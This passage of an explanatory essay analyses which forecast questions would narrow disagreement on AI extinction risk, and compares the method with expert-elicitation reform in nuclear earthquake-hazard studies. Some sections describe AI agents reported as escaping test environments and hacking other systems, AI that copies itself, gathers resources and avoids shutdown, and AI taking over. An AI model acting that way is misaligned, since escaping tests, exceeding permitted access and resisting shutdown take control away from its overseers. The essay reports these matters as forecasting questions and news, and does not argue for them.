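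Most questions scored lower than this. The highest-scoring question for the skeptics as a group was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030, with a median score of 1.15% of the maximum. For the concerned group, the highest-scoring question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk (2.43%). Each group would learn most from changes of mind among people who reasoned like its own members. The median skeptic would not change their estimate at all because of the alignment researchers.

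A declared war between major powers lasting at least a year would also raise the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 40%. The answers to six other questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems, would not change the median person's estimate on either side.

### Blake and Yael

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, the formula for their disagreement simplifies to:

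disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

A question's value of discrimination is how much two people disagree now minus how much they would disagree, on average, after learning the answer. If the value is positive, the question is a convergent crux and the answer should bring them closer together; if it is negative, the question is a divergent crux and the answer should drive them further apart.

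The strongest convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two versions of this question were the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

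Blake and a concerned participant called Yael were the median pair for the more detailed version.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To average the last two gaps, Rosenberg and colleagues need a single probability of "yes". They use the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives 22.2%. The disagreement then falls by 5.35%, which they express as a reduction in the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 points. (Averaging the gaps directly gives 21.7 points, because the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic formula.)

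Neither person expects to move towards the other. Yael sees a 31.5% chance of a "yes", which would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5%, and a 68.5% chance of a "no", which would lower it to 19.4%. These average out at 22.9%, Yael's current estimate. The gap shrinks only because the calculation puts the chance of "yes" at 22.2% instead of Yael's 31.5%, which brings Yael's average estimate after the answer down to 21.9%. Blake's average estimate hardly changes.

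Learning the answer to a question brings two people's views closer when they disagree about how likely an event is but agree about what it would mean. Riley, a concerned participant, gave the METR question a 55% chance of "yes", while Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement, mostly by making Riley less worried if it is "no".

The question about alignment researchers has the opposite effect. Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's figure would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they did not. A skeptic called Claire, who put the risk at 0.0000001%, saw only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds, and her own estimate would not move if they did. If Claire is right about those odds, the expected gap grows from 30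 points to about 33.

For the median pair, a single crux explained only about 5% of the disagreement. Surprising answers to several cruxes might together explain much more, but nobody knows how much because the institute tested them one at a time.

### One event, opposite conclusions

The participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every skeptic. But the participants could not agree on what such growth would mean, so the question is less useful as a crux than it looks.

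| If explosive growth occurs, AI risk is | Concerned | Skeptics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lower | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Even within the concerned group, two members interpreted explosive growth very differently. Vincent thought that AI capable of transforming the economy would have a lot in common with AI capable of ending the world, so explosive growth would raise Vincent's estimate from 30% to 60%. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. If the economy grew that fast under this definition, people must have learned to control very powerful systems, so Stella's estimate would fall from 10% to 1%. Explosive growth would therefore widen the gap between their estimates from 20 points to 59.

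The question's wording explains part of the disagreement, and including output from uncontrolled AI might have brought the sides closer. The rest concerns whether the ability to control useful AI would carry over to more powerful AI, which makes the argument harder to settle with economic data.

People may also misjudge how events would change their estimates. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly disasters caused by AI would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their estimate without the disasters. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying more attention. Both measures depend on such conditional answers, so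 small differences in the rankings mean little.

### What has happened since

Most of the crux questions run until 2030 and generally cannot resolve to "no" before then, but one already seems to have a "yes". It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from either Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, is on both lists. Under the question's terms, a panel from Open Philanthropy has to confirm that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

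The skeptics had given a "yes" on this question a 20% chance, and the concerned group only 10%. By their own conditional forecasts, a "yes" should lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 23.75% to 20% and raise the median skeptic's from 0.10% to 0.12%. This major AI achievement should therefore hardly affect their disagreement.

The METR question is harder to judge. In December 2026, Reuters reported disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Escaping from a test is not enough for a "yes", although it resembles what the question was about. An evaluation project would have to conclude that the models have all three abilities under realistic conditions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong observed that one version of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the rest, because the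 largest models run on specialized hardware and moving one would take a team of human engineers.

Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it sought power. Hacking on its own initiative would count as seeking power, but the test would be met only if the developers then tried to disable or destroy the system. One person could therefore see an incident as the warning they had predicted, while another saw it as an event that did not meet the agreed test.

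The institute has scored the short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

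These results give neither side much reason to defer to the other. Faster progress should worry skeptics who thought 2100 was too early for AI that could kill everyone. But most participants already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mainly about what would happen next. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve in 2030 should help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. Even a clear answer wouldn't show how well skill at predicting 2030 carries over to predicting 2100.

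### Better questions from conditional trees

The weak cruxes might have been poor questions. The institute explored this in its conditional trees project, published in 2024. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and arranged the events as branches in a simplified Bayesian network. In such a tree, an expert might first estimate the probability of a serious AI accident by 2030, and then the probability of a strong government response with and without the accident.

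The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts for some of them, and for popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. On average, the new questions about 2030 were roughly nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Careful interviews therefore seem to produce better questions than a forecasting site's users do. But the test measured how much the answers would change the views of eight superforecasters, and the METR question shows that informative questions are not always the ones that narrow disagreement. A question can be very informative to both sides and still move their views in opposite directions, as the one about explosive growth did with Vincent and Stella. The trees could help by showing where two people's reasoning diverges, provided both accept the same branches.

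### Two estimates of earthquake hazard

Breaking expert estimates into their parts worked better in nuclear engineering. In the 1980s, two groups estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the power companies. Both relied heavily on expert judgment because large earthquakes are rare there. At many sites, Livermore's mean estimates were far higher than EPRI's, although the medians were closer.

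Both groups used the same basic calculation. For each area where earthquakes start, they estimated how many occur each year and the chance that one of them would shake the plant harder than a given level:

yearly rate of strong shaking = sum over all areas of (earthquakes per year × chance that one shakes the plant that hard)

Because they agreed on the formula, they could compare the inputs. Much of the gap came from the part of the calculation that predicts how quickly shaking weakens with distance. One of Livermore's five experts on this used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did, and it dominated the average.

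One expert can raise the mean of a group's estimates far above the median. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for almost all of it. Livermore later questioned its experts again with better procedures, and its new estimates were much closer to EPRI's.

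The dispute led the commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Robert Budnitz, who had also helped review the Reactor Safety Study, chaired it. In 1997 the committee concluded that differences like those between the two studies came more from how the groups had used their experts than from the science.

The SSHAC procedure separates arguing for a model from judging it. Proponents present their preferred models and the data behind them. Evaluators question the proponents and then weigh all the models, including ones they dislike. An integrator makes sure the final distribution represents the range of views that informed specialists would hold after seeing the evidence. An expert with an unusual model can still influence the result, but must first defend the model to colleagues.

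### Why it worked better for earthquakes

The earthquake experts shared a model, so any disagreement about the total could be traced to its inputs. Seismologists can measure one of these, how shaking weakens with distance, whenever a small earthquake occurs. Analysts can also trace disagreements about AI to particular inputs, as in the comparison of Carlsmith's premises with the superforecasters' answers. But the largest source of disagreement there was whether people could stop a misaligned AI from taking over, and nobody has records of that.

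Small earthquakes also provide good evidence about large ones. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so a few decades of small tremors help seismologists estimate the rate of large ones. The participants in the AI debate did not agree on any such rule. Some expected small disasters to be a sign of larger ones, while others expected them to prompt the response that would prevent larger ones.

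SSHAC also does not require anyone to change their mind. A regulator needs a defensible estimate of the hazard at a particular plant, and a distribution that includes the minority's view can provide one. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether people would adopt each other's beliefs, which is much harder to achieve. If the institute had asked participants to describe the full range of informed opinion instead of their own, their answers might have been closer together.

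Someone would still have to decide whose opinions count as informed. Seismologists could broadly agree on who the specialists were, but the participants in the AI debate could not, since each side would learn most from a change of mind among its own kind of expert. An integrator who gave equal weight to superforecasters and alignment researchers would produce a very different distribution from an integrator who trusted only one of these groups.

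The agreement between Livermore and EPRI also did not prove that their new estimates were right. The shaking that matters most for a nuclear plant may occur less than once in 10,000 years, so no one can check the estimates directly. But engineers can test the models that relate shaking to distance against every new recording, and replace the ones that fail.
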